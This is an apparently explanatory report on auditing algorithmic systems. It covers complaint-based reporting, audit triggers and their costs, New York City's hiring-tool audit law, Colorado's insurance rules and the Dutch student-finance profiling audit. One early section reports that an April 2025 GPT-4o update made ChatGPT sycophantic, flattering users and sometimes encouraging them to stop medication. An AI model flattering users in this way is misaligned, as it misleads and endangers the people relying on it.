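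Some smaller projects have turned individual experience into useful statistics. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to install a browser extension and flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. The results showed that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos and that people outside the English-speaking world were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed the algorithm because of the study. FairFare, which collects pay data from rideshare drivers, had a clearer effect. Drivers used its figures to organise, and Dai and colleagues say the figures directly influenced legislation.

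Dai and colleagues also acknowledge in their 2026 proposal that people might submit false reports to manipulate the results, as happens when crowds post hostile reviews of a film or a restaurant. Verification would help, but extra forms discourage some people with genuine complaints. They leave finding the right balance to trials of real systems, and they know of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

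### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, users exposed a fault in GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI's own tests had missed. An update released on 24 and 25 April had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too readily. Users posted examples online, including some in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

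OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that by Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that the update was behaving badly. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Public complaints were not its only evidence, because it was also monitoring usage and other internal signals, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread user reports before the reversal.

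The new version had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, yet none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI also thinks that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have contributed to the sycophancy. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a high rating can reward behaviour that later causes harm. A written complaint is much better evidence because it describes what went wrong.

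The complaints worked quickly partly because the product had so many users, 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The behaviour also affected many kinds of conversation, and users could demonstrate it with a screenshot, which was often funny. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a crude tally of the reports.

Dai and colleagues contrast this with stories on Reddit about people whose long conversations with ChatGPT had apparently fed spiritual delusions. Some cases had lasted for weeks and could not be due to the April update alone. The stories reached national magazines, but they spread as accounts of individual crises, and no single joke or screenshot could convey the pattern. They think this may have weakened the pressure on OpenAI, but recognise that the problem was also much harder to fix than one bad update.

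Automated analysis could find some of the less conspicuous complaints. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts large collections of social media posts to find new kinds of AI harm without waiting for experts to revise their categories. The software can detect a harm only after people write about it. A woman rejected by the warehouse operator's tool would have little to post about, because her rejection email would look the same whether or not the tool had treated her fairly.

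## When a full independent audit should follow

If the warehouse operator's tool wrongly rejects a woman, she has little reason to complain, and the operator's yearly check may cover too few applicants to reveal a pattern. A full audit might find the problem, but something has to trigger it, so the choice of trigger determines which harms an auditor can find.

### Eight possible triggers

| Trigger | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss | Cost |
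|---|---|---|---|
| Harm found | Clear harms in well-kept records | Harms the deployer did not measure, could not detect or preferred not to report | Few audits |
| Harm plausible | Nearly every harmful system | Little, if assessors are honest about what is plausible | An audit of almost every system |
| Numerical threshold | Large gaps in whatever the rule measures | Gaps just inside the threshold, small groups, harms that nobody has put a number on | Cheap to apply; the number of audits depends on the threshold |
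| Material change | Faults that arrive with an update or a new cutoff | Faults present from the start, gradual drift | One audit per change, plus arguments about what counts as a change |
| Number of complaints | Harms that people can see | Hidden harms, groups that rarely complain | Few audits, but somebody has to run a complaints system |
| Fixed date | Harms that nobody suspected | Changes made just after an audit, until the next one | One audit per system per period |
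| Random draw | A fair sample of everything, including unsuspected harms | Most harmful systems outside the sample | Whatever the regulator decides to spend |
| Regulator's order | Harms that reach the regulator through the press, whistleblowers or other agencies | Anything the regulator doesn't hear about or lacks the staff to pursue | Few audits, but skilled public staff |

The Senate bill uses two triggers, plausible harm before release and harm found afterwards. Older audit systems use most of the other triggers. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares 13 American audit schemes from outside AI. Five are universal, covering children's products, organic food, company accounts, nursing homes and greenhouse gas reports in California. The Federal Communications Commission picks certified telecoms equipment at random for further tests, and the Food and Drug Administration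 audits clinical trials after complaints. In four of the five universal schemes, the audited company pays, which probably helps explain why they can be universal. Agencies that do their own inspections more often wait for a complaint or a sign of risk, because they don't have the staff to visit everyone.

Complaints can be a useful guide. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' results at later inspections. But they also cite evidence that people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report street problems to a city hotline, so auditors who follow complaints may neglect the places that most need auditing. A fixed number of complaints is a particularly poor trigger. With a threshold of 20, a hospital chain with 50,000 applicants would be audited if one applicant in 2,500 complained, but the warehouse operator,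 with 200 applicants, would be audited only if one in ten did.

The weakness of fixed audit dates is that everyone can prepare for them. A study of 205 English hospitals found that patients rated them as cleaner during inspection periods. Similarly, an employer could lower its cutoff for the month whose records an auditor will check, although an auditor who takes the whole year's records is harder to fool.

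It is hard to define which changes are material enough to require an audit. A rule that covered only new versions of the model would have missed the warehouse operator's higher cutoff, but auditing every new setting would mean constant audits. The rule could reasonably start with changes to a cutoff, the training data or the kind of job the tool screens for.

A regulator's order is the most flexible trigger because the regulator can respond to evidence that no rule anticipated. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that some regulators in Australia and the Netherlands already have powers to audit algorithms. These powers are useful only if the regulators have the staff to use them.

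### When an audit is worth its cost

A simple rule helps in choosing between these triggers. An audit is worth doing when:

probability of harm, given the evidence × loss the audit would avert > cost of the audit

An audit can be expected to avert only part of the harm a system does, because the auditor may miss the problem and the deployer may not fix it. Suppose a harmful hiring tool costs applicants $1 million a year in lost wages. If an auditor has an 80% chance of finding the fault and the employer then has a 50% chance of fixing it within the year, the audit averts 0.8 × 0.5 × $1 million = $400,000 on average. If the audit costs $50,000, it is worth doing when the probability that the tool is harmful is above 50,000 ÷ 400,000, or 12.5%. If nobody ever acted on audits, they would avert no losses and could not be justified on these grounds, however likely the harm.

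In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 100 are harmful. A screening assessment catches half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 45 | 95 | 53% |
| Not flagged | 50 | 855 | 905 | 5.5% |
| All systems | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

With a threshold of 12.5%, the regulator should require audits of the 95 flagged systems but not of the other 905. Before the check, every system had a 10% chance of being harmful, too low to justify auditing any of them. The check misses half of the harmful systems, but it makes audits worthwhile by identifying a small group in which harmful systems are more common.

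Whether a full audit should follow depends on how large a loss it would avert. Auditing an unflagged system pays for itself if the loss averted is more than 18.1 times the audit's cost (905 ÷ 50), or $905,000 here. Above that figure, the regulator should audit every system, whatever the screening result. Below 1.9 times the cost, or $95,000, even the flagged systems aren't worth auditing. A single trigger for every kind of system is therefore hard to defend. Software that sets disabled people's hours of home care could easily belong in the top range, and software that sorts applications for a summer job might belong in the bottom one.

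The employer pays for the audit, but rejected applicants bear most of the loss. An employer that considered only its own costs would count only the harm that might lead to lawsuits or bad publicity, so it would order too few audits. This is the main economic reason for a legal trigger instead of leaving the decision to the employer.

### Random audits of systems that passed

In practice, nobody has all the figures in the table above. The regulator sees 95 flags and learns from the audits that 50 of the flagged systems are harmful. It cannot see the 50 harmful systems that passed the check, so it might conclude that the check works well because more than half of the flags were right.

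The regulator can estimate how many harmful systems the check missed by auditing a random sample of the unflagged ones. If 50 of the 905 unflagged systems are harmful, an audit of 90 should find about five. The regulator doesn't know the total in advance, but it can estimate it from the sample. Five out of 90 is 5.6%, and 5.6% of 905 is about 50, so the check missed roughly as many harmful systems as it caught.

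The estimate is rough. A 95% confidence interval for five out of 90 runs from about 20 to 110 missed systems, so the check catches between roughly 30% and 70% of the harmful ones. Even so, a regulator that had assumed the check catches 90% would know it was wrong. A much smaller sample would be less useful, because 20 random audits would have about a one-in-three chance of finding no harmful systems. The method also assumes that the auditors miss nothing. If they find only 80% of real harms, the 90 audits will turn up about four, and the estimate of missed systems will fall to 40.

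Under the cost rule, random audits lose money. Each costs $50,000 and has a 5.5% chance of averting $400,000 in harm, an expected benefit of about $22,000. But the rule omits the value of information and deterrence. Random audits show a regulator how much its check misses, so it can tighten the check for all 1,000 systems. The IRS examines some tax returns at random to get this kind of information. Random audits also give deployers more reason to do the check properly, since they might be audited whatever the check finds.

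The regulator can select some systems for audit at a higher rate than others. It could randomly draw one in five of the systems that affect health or income and one in twenty of the rest, then weight the results to account for the difference. Every system needs some chance of selection, because the regulator can't use the sample to learn about systems that could never be selected.

### Why a deployer might prefer to find nothing

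Under a "harm found" trigger, a deployer that reports finding harm has to pay for an audit and may be sued. Suppose the warehouse operator has found harm. If it reports this honestly, it will pay $50,000 for the audit and probably another $150,000 in legal claims, for a total of $200,000.

If it files a false clean result instead, it pays only if someone finds out. With a 10% chance of a random audit that uncovers the harm, the expected cost of lying is 10% of $200,000 plus the penalty for lying. Honesty is cheaper only if:

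penalty > $200,000 × (1 − 0.10) ÷ 0.10 = $1.8 million

The penalty would have to exceed $19.8 million with a 1% chance of discovery, but only $600,000 with a 25% chance. Complaints and whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery, and many managers wouldn't lie to a regulator even if it paid. The calculation still shows why a heavy fine is a weak deterrent when there is almost no inspection.

Outright lying is probably the lesser problem, because an employer can avoid finding harm without it. The employer can leave race out of its records, or test each small site separately so that no result is statistically significant, and then truthfully report that it identified no harm. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes research on "deliberate ignorance" in other regulated fields, where firms facing legal risk avoid producing the evidence. Some of this avoidance may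 be sincere. One auditor told Groves and colleagues about clients who did not collect data on ethnicity or gender because it was sensitive, and who then argued that without the data there could be no bias.

A penalty for false statements does nothing about this. A better remedy is to specify in advance what the deployer must measure, and to treat a missing or inconclusive result as a reason to investigate further. Lawmakers could also encourage companies to disclose problems by creating a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some penalties if it reports a problem itself. A broad safe harbour would be unfair to the people harmed, who might lose their claim to compensation. One that covers only regulatory fines seems a better compromise, though the employer would still face the lawsuits it may fear most.

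Another option is to require the audit whatever the deployer finds. New York City has tried this with hiring tools.

### New York City's yearly audits

Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary.

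This is much narrower than the full audit discussed so far. The auditor doesn't have to consider age or disability, or examine how recruiters use the scores. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require an employer to change or stop using a tool that performs badly. Its sponsors expected publicity to prompt those changes, since applicants could avoid employers with poor results and vendors would compete to sell fairer tools.

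An employer can avoid the audit by deciding that the law doesn't apply to its tool, but not by reporting that it found no harm. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with the same software can therefore decide differently, and an outsider can't check either decision. Groves and colleagues attribute the narrow definition to industry lobbying.

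Wright and colleagues measured the result in October and November 2023. They trained 155 students to search employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted the notice the law requires for candidates, and 11 had posted both. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

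These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no visible report might not use such a tool, might have judged its tool out of scope, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have hidden the report somewhere obscure on its site. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether it complied. The sample also over-represented employers that recruit Cornell graduates, but its low numbers are consistent with later searches.

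#### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest collection in *Auditing the Audits*. In more than a year of searching, they found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of position. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. The law requires a new audit every year that a tool is in use, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool.

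In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, whereas Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The results differ partly because the required categories produce up to 23 ratios per audit, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. Many of the groups are also small, so some of the low ratios are likely due to chance. If the city had ordered a deeper examination whenever any ratio fell below 0.8, more than half of these audits would have led to one, so that trigger would be very sensitive and probably wasteful.

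Missing data could change many of the results. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Suppose a tool selects half of 100 White applicants and half of 100 Black applicants, and rejects 50 more whose race nobody recorded. If all 50 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 50 out of 150, or 33%, and the impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of applicants with missing data. Under the most extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share was 28%.

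Some audits contained little evidence about the employer that posted them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Pooling can hide a serious gap, as with the warehouse's 0.50 and the developer's pooled 0.93. Another 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of real applicants, which the law allows when real data are too scarce. In at least one case the scores came from a random number generator, so the tool would pass every yearly audit regardless of how it treated real applicants.

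Readers can also rarely use the reports to follow a tool over time. Without version numbers, Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell whether a change in the ratios between 2023 and 2024 came from new software or new applicants. An audit trigger based on material change would require version numbers from the start.

#### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most liked the aim of the law but did not think it worked well. Their most practical complaint was that data was hard to get. The law places duties only on employers, so auditors often had to persuade software vendors that had no legal obligation to cooperate. One described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor", and others ran into non-disclosure agreements.

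The sampling rules were loose enough that, one auditor said, someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that would give excellent results. Auditors also disagreed about who counted as independent, and some early audits came from another department of the same employer.

The interviews also contain some evidence of benefit. One auditor thought the process had made clients document their systems in one place and discuss them for the first time. Another found that clients who had shared little data gave full access once the early results showed a problem. One company told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used such tools for jobs in New York, although this helps applicants only if its human recruiters are fairer than the software.

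Employers have reasons not to publish bad results. Several audit firms reported clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues think lawyers may have advised this, because a federal agency or a rejected applicant could use a published ratio below 0.8 as evidence. The maximum city fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues argue that federal or private cases could cost much more. The first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring, with a company whose software screened out older applicants, was smaller, at $365,000. But employers weigh the city fine they expect to pay, not the maximum, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

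#### How the city enforced the law

The State Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. Besides the misdirected hotline calls, the review found that the city had checked companies' published audits without using its own formal workbook or consulting its technology office. That may explain why the Comptroller found so many more potential problems in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits under the law and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

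The city agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, conduct closer reviews and check that employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody has complained about. It cited a lack of resources and of evidence of widespread non-compliance, although an agency that mostly waits for complaints would have little such evidence.

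New York therefore requires yearly audits but relies mainly on complaints to enforce the requirement. The law's record is good evidence that a yearly duty fails when employers decide whether it applies and nobody checks. It is much weaker evidence against yearly audits themselves, since most employers never entered the system. The City Council has since ordered a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees, in *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026).

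### A numerical threshold for Colorado's insurers

The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* contains a much more exact trigger. It would apply to life insurers that use outside data, such as credit scores, shopping habits or social media, or algorithms built on such data. It is separate from the state's general AI law.

Each year the insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, as Elzayn and colleagues did for taxpayers. It would then follow these steps for applications:

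1. Compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for White applicants, with the option of allowing for age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of the policy.
2. If no difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, stop.
3. If a difference is significant but smaller than five percentage points, stop.
4. If it is five points or more, test each variable in the model to find which ones contribute to it.

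A similar test for prices would lead to further testing if a group's premiums differed significantly from White customers' and were at least 5% above the average for all policies. The insurer would do all the testing itself and report to the regulator. The draft doesn't require an independent auditor, even for the further testing.

Requiring a gap to be both statistically significant and above a minimum size spares large insurers from investigating trivial gaps, but small insurers can still miss large ones. An insurer with 100 applicants in each group and the same six-point gap as the supermarket would usually stop at step 2.

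How serious a five-point gap is also depends on the approval rates. If an insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 86% of Black applicants, the gap is four points and testing stops. But the insurer refuses 14% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants, so the refusal rate is 40% higher for Black applicants. With the same approval rate for White applicants, the four-fifths rule would allow the Black approval rate to fall to 72%. The Colorado threshold is therefore far stricter than the usual American one, but a gap that many people would think serious can still pass it.

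The last step has a more basic flaw. The insurer would run its model of approvals twice, with and without race, and compare the weight on each outside variable. If a variable's weight shows "any difference", the draft classes that variable as unfairly discriminatory and requires the insurer to fix the problem. But adding race to the model will change the weight of almost any variable even slightly related to race, if only a little, so nearly all of them would fail under a literal reading. The final version would need a minimum size for the difference here too.

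In a bulletin reissued on 10 June 2026, the regulator confirmed that it had not yet adopted final testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Until it does, insurers need not describe such tests in their annual reports.

A broader regulation on governance and risk management is in force. Since 15 October 2025 it has covered private car and health insurers as well as life insurers, according to a notice from the Colorado Division of Insurance. Car and health insurers had to comply by 1 July 2026, and must report by that date and every year after it (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Colorado thus requires insurers to report on how they manage their algorithms by a fixed date, but sets no numerical threshold at which they must investigate further.

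### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Since 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes. Limiting the requirement to very large companies keeps down the cost of auditing.

The cost rule supports this approach. If an audit costs $2 million and would avert $200 million of harm across a continent, a 1% chance of harm is enough to justify it. A company with a platform that size also can't plausibly claim to have too little data. And because the trigger is the number of users, the company gains nothing by failing to find harm.

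But the number of users is only a rough guide to the stakes. The hiring tool in the invented case affects 4,000 applicants a year, so a similar threshold would never cover it, although missing out on a job matters far more than seeing a badly chosen video. A threshold for hiring, credit or benefits would have to reflect how serious the decisions are as well as how many people they affect.

Raji and colleagues also argued in 2022, when the Act was still a proposal, that platforms of this kind are too large for any single auditor to examine in full. They recommended giving auditors precise questions drawn from existing law. For example, an auditor can investigate whether an advertising system breaks a particular rule against housing discrimination, but "Is there bias?" is too vague. A yearly deadline ensures that an audit happens, but without a defined question the auditor may examine whatever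 is easiest to measure.

### Whether to audit every system

The most obvious objection to universal audits is the expense. Auditing all 1,000 systems in the example would cost $50 million. Auditing the 95 flagged systems would find 50 harmful ones, at a cost of $95,000 for each harmful system found. Auditing the other 905 would find another 50, but at $905,000 each, because most of those systems are harmless.

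Mandatory audits can also become a formality. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit company built to automate compliance with the New York law. Automation makes the calculations cheaper and could reduce arithmetical errors (Gerchick and colleagues found several). But it can't detect that a recruiter ignores low scorers or that the online test freezes. One auditor in the New York collection issued "passed" verdicts even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit where that auditor had failed anyone.

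The supply of auditors is also limited. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) found only 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. Just 11 firms conducted the New York audits whose auditors Gerchick and colleagues could identify, and three of them produced more than half of the reports. If a law suddenly required thousands of full audits, inexperienced firms would probably conduct many of them, and audits of the systems most likely to be harmful would be delayed along with the rest.

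Supporters of universal audits have good replies. Demand for audits creates supply, and the New York law created a market for auditors despite its low take-up. The cost per system should fall when many deployers use the same tool, because one examination of the model can serve all twenty employers, leaving only each employer's own use to check. Most importantly, a deployer has no reason to avoid finding harm if an audit will happen anyway. The $905,000 figure also depends on the screening assessment working as described. If deployers learn to avoid finding harm, the assessment might flag 20 systems instead of 95, and far more of the harmful systems would pass.

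These replies are convincing where the stakes are high. A full audit on a fixed date seems worth the money for decisions about medical care or basic income, as it does for nursing homes. For other systems, combining audits of flagged systems with random audits is better value. Auditing the 95 flagged systems and 90 others chosen at random should find about 55 harmful systems, whereas 185 random audits would find about 18. A regulator would still need the power to order an audit after a major change or a credible set of complaints, since either could happen between yearly checks.

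The combination burdens innocent deployers, because about 85 of the 90 random audits would examine systems that did no harm, at employers that had passed their own checks. The random audits mainly produce knowledge for the regulator and the public, so there is a good case for paying for them from public funds, at $4.5 million a year in this example.

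## What an independent audit can establish

An audit is worth paying for only if it can reveal more than the deployer's own check. At the warehouse operator, the yearly check produces one figure, an impact ratio of 0.5 for women. An auditor can verify that figure against the original records, estimate how many people the system harmed, look for affected groups that nobody thought to compare, and identify which part of the process is responsible.

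The size of the harm depends on how the auditor defines it. If the operator had interviewed women at the men's rate, 25 more women would have had an interview. If the auditor counts only women who would have done the job well, the number falls to eight, because the operator in the earlier example rejected 15 of the 35 suitable women and would have rejected seven at the men's error rate. The operator's records don't contain the second number, but an auditor could estimate it if some rejected applicants were interviewed at random.

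### Finding the cause

Each possible cause has its own remedy, and often a different company has to apply it.

| Possible cause | What the auditor does | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Scores pairs of invented applications that differ in one detail, such as a career break | The score changes although the detail is irrelevant to the job |
| The deployer's inputs | Rescores the real applications without the employer's own extra questions | The gap shrinks |
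| The cutoff | Uses the stored scores to work out who would have passed at other cutoffs | The gap depends heavily on the cutoff |
| Staff decisions | Gives recruiters identical applications with men's and women's names assigned at random | Recruiters choose the men's names more often |
| A difference that existed before the system | Looks at a holdout group, whose applications recruiters judged without a score | The gap is just as large without the tool |

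Suppose the auditor gets the warehouse's stored scores and counts how many applicants survived each step:

| Step | Men (of 100) | Women (of 100) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above 60, the old cutoff | 80 | 72 | 0.90 |
| Scored above 75, the new cutoff | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Got an interview | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |

Raising the cutoff multiplied the ratio by 0.74, and the recruiters' choices multiplied it by another 0.75, so the two steps contributed about equally and account for most of the gap. The difference at the old cutoff is small enough to be due to chance, but the recruiters' part probably isn't, since they interviewed 83% of the men who passed and 63% of the women who did.

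The model also contributes to the harm. The higher cutoff does harm only because the model gives women fewer very high scores. A cutoff of 60 would do little harm with this model, and even a cutoff of 75 would do none if the model scored both groups alike. The developer and the operator could therefore each have prevented the problem.

The auditor can also check the inputs. For example, the operator may have added a question about employment gaps, and the tool marks applicants down for them. If the auditor rescores all 200 applications without that question, and 54 women pass instead of 40 while the number of men stays at 60, the ratio at the new cutoff rises to 0.90. The question would then explain most of the disparity that had seemed to come from the cutoff, and the operator could delete it.

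The recruiters may also have had a reason that the scores don't reflect, such as the forklift licence. The auditor can compare men and women with the same score and the same licence, but can't match them on anything the operator didn't record. The experiment with random names avoids this problem, but it detects only the effect of the name. If the gap existed before the tool, the tool didn't create it, but the gap could still be unjustified.

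### What each level of access allows

Not every auditor can run all these tests.

| Access | What the auditor can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Whether the reported figures fit together and meet a threshold | Whether the records were complete, and which step produced a gap |
| Outputs on request | How the model responds when one detail changes | Who really applied, and what the deployer did with the scores |
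| Individual records | The size of the gap at each step, and which groups it affects | Why the model gives the scores it does |
| The model and its training data | What the model learned to predict, and which inputs drive its scores | How the deployer uses it, unless the auditor has the records too |

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should at least have black-box access, meaning they can query the system and see its answers. With this access, an auditor can attribute any difference in the answers to the system itself and use the same test on different software, while the company keeps its code secret. Cen and Alur acknowledge that such a test can't establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, but they think auditors often don't need full access to the training process.

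*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a model and see its outputs. Access to the model's inner workings lets auditors interpret it more thoroughly, and documents, data and the developer's own test results help them decide what to test. The paper also argues that auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results.

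For an auditor examining a hiring tool, the documentation is probably more useful than the model's internal numbers. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias in the hospital software because they knew it predicted cost. An auditor can learn a fact like that from one sentence of documentation, but might need thousands of queries to infer it.

A few accurate totals can be more useful to an auditor than a large file of individual records, because companies often alter records to protect privacy before handing them over. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits that made a simple comparison between groups for two models, one predicting whether offenders would reoffend and the other predicting healthcare coverage. They found that removing or anonymising data could sharply increase the errors in audits that used individual records. One common technique replaces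 real records with artificial ones that have similar statistics, but it can leave out unusual people, who are more likely to belong to minorities. Adding a little random noise to a table of totals does less damage, since no single person affects the totals much.

An auditor hired by the warehouse operator can get the operator's records, but may need the developer's help to get other evidence. If the licence allows it, the auditor could get black-box access without the developer's help by submitting invented applications through the operator's account. Rescoring old applications with one question removed, or learning what the model was trained to predict, would normally require the developer's cooperation.

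### The Dutch student-finance audit

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a simple risk profile to help decide whose address to check. The profile gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents' home. Staff went down a list ranked by score and chose students for home visits.

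The criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court judgments, but Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) found no sign that parliament, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about possible bias in them. In 2019 DUO examined whether the profile discriminated directly and correctly concluded that it did not, because the profile didn't use a student's origin. DUO doesn't seem to have considered indirect discrimination.

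In June 2023 journalists reported that, according to lawyers for students accused of misusing the grant, 367 of their 376 clients had a migration background. People who hire lawyers aren't a random sample of those accused, but that alone was hard to accept as the explanation for a share of 98%. In response to the reporting, DUO commissioned the non-profit Algorithm Audit to investigate.

#### Measuring bias without recorded ethnicity

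DUO keeps no record of students' origin, so the first report couldn't measure ethnic bias, but it found that staff were counting distance from parents a second time, on top of the risk score. In 2014, students with the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a home visit. The probable reason was that work instructions told staff to look for students living near their parents.

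For the second report, DUO sent its student records to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which has records of where people and their parents were born. The office returned only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, for 1,401 groups of students, so the auditors never learned any individual's origin. The consultancy PwC had examined the same process for the education ministry using migration statistics by postcode, and could conclude only that it was not certain DUO had treated similar cases alike.

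With the new totals, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) could track students through the whole process. "Non-European background" here means that the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

| Group in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Labelled high risk by the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% |
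| Received a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk label, and 6.2 times as likely to be on the list for a visit. The second figure includes the effect of the first. The published totals make it possible to separate the two. If staff had chosen at random within the high, low and unknown risk groups, about 32% of the students they picked would have had a non-European background. The real share was 63%, so the profile took the share from 22% to 32% and most of the remaining increase came from the manual selection. (The totals by risk group cover 3,180 students rather than 2,810, perhaps because some visits never took place.)

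Staff started with the highest scores, which could account for some of that increase. But even in the highest risk category, only 43.5% of students had a non-European background, compared with 73.9% of the high-risk students whom staff selected. The 2019 figures also suggest that manual selection contributed. That year, the profile was slightly less likely to label these students high-risk than students of Dutch origin, yet staff were 3.6 times as likely to select them.

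The auditors could explain well how the profile contributed to the disparity. In 2014, 63.3% of students on the lowest level of vocational course had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. Students who lived near their parents were also much more likely to have a non-European background. The profile gave lower scores to older students, who more often had a non-European background, but this did not cancel out the effects of education level and distance from parents.

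The auditors found that the manual selection caused most of the harm, but why it was so uneven was outside the scope of their study. They found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and suggested that the instructions might be responsible, for example because they exempted student houses from visits.

#### The question the audit left open

The audit also could not determine whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of confirmed cases in this group mainly to excessive checking. The totals only partly support this, because extra visits alone would not raise the rate of misuse found per visit, which was 60% for students with a non-European background and 17% for other students. Students with a non-European background may have misused the grant more often, staff may have had stronger evidence before visiting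 them, or inspectors may have judged the groups differently. According to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, students won one in four of the court cases, so findings of misuse were not always right.

DUO had done too few random checks to compare rates of misuse between groups. Its two random samples, of 387 and 293 students, found about 25 cases in total. Whatever the true rates were, these students were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

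The minister had already withdrawn the profile and told DUO to check students at random, which should also supply the missing data. The government apologised in 2024. That October, a Dutch court ruled that evidence from an indirectly discriminatory process is invalid, and in November the minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, according to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. The Dutch data protection authority separately found that DUO had breached privacy law, as DataGuidance reports.

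#### Looking for groups that nobody named

The auditors knew which group to look at because journalists had told them. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, went back to the same data to see whether software could have found the affected students without that hint. Their method works as follows:

1. Put all the students in one cluster.
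2. Find the cluster in which the outcome, here a high-risk label, varies most, and split it into two clusters of similar students.
3. Repeat until any further split would make a cluster too small.
4. Use a separate 20% of the students to test whether the clusters really differ, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests.

For 2014, the method produced three clusters. In one, with 35,042 students, half had a high-risk label, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. Students in this cluster were more likely than average to be on vocational courses and to live close to their parents. Holstege and colleagues estimated from the official totals that 41% of them had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other clusters.

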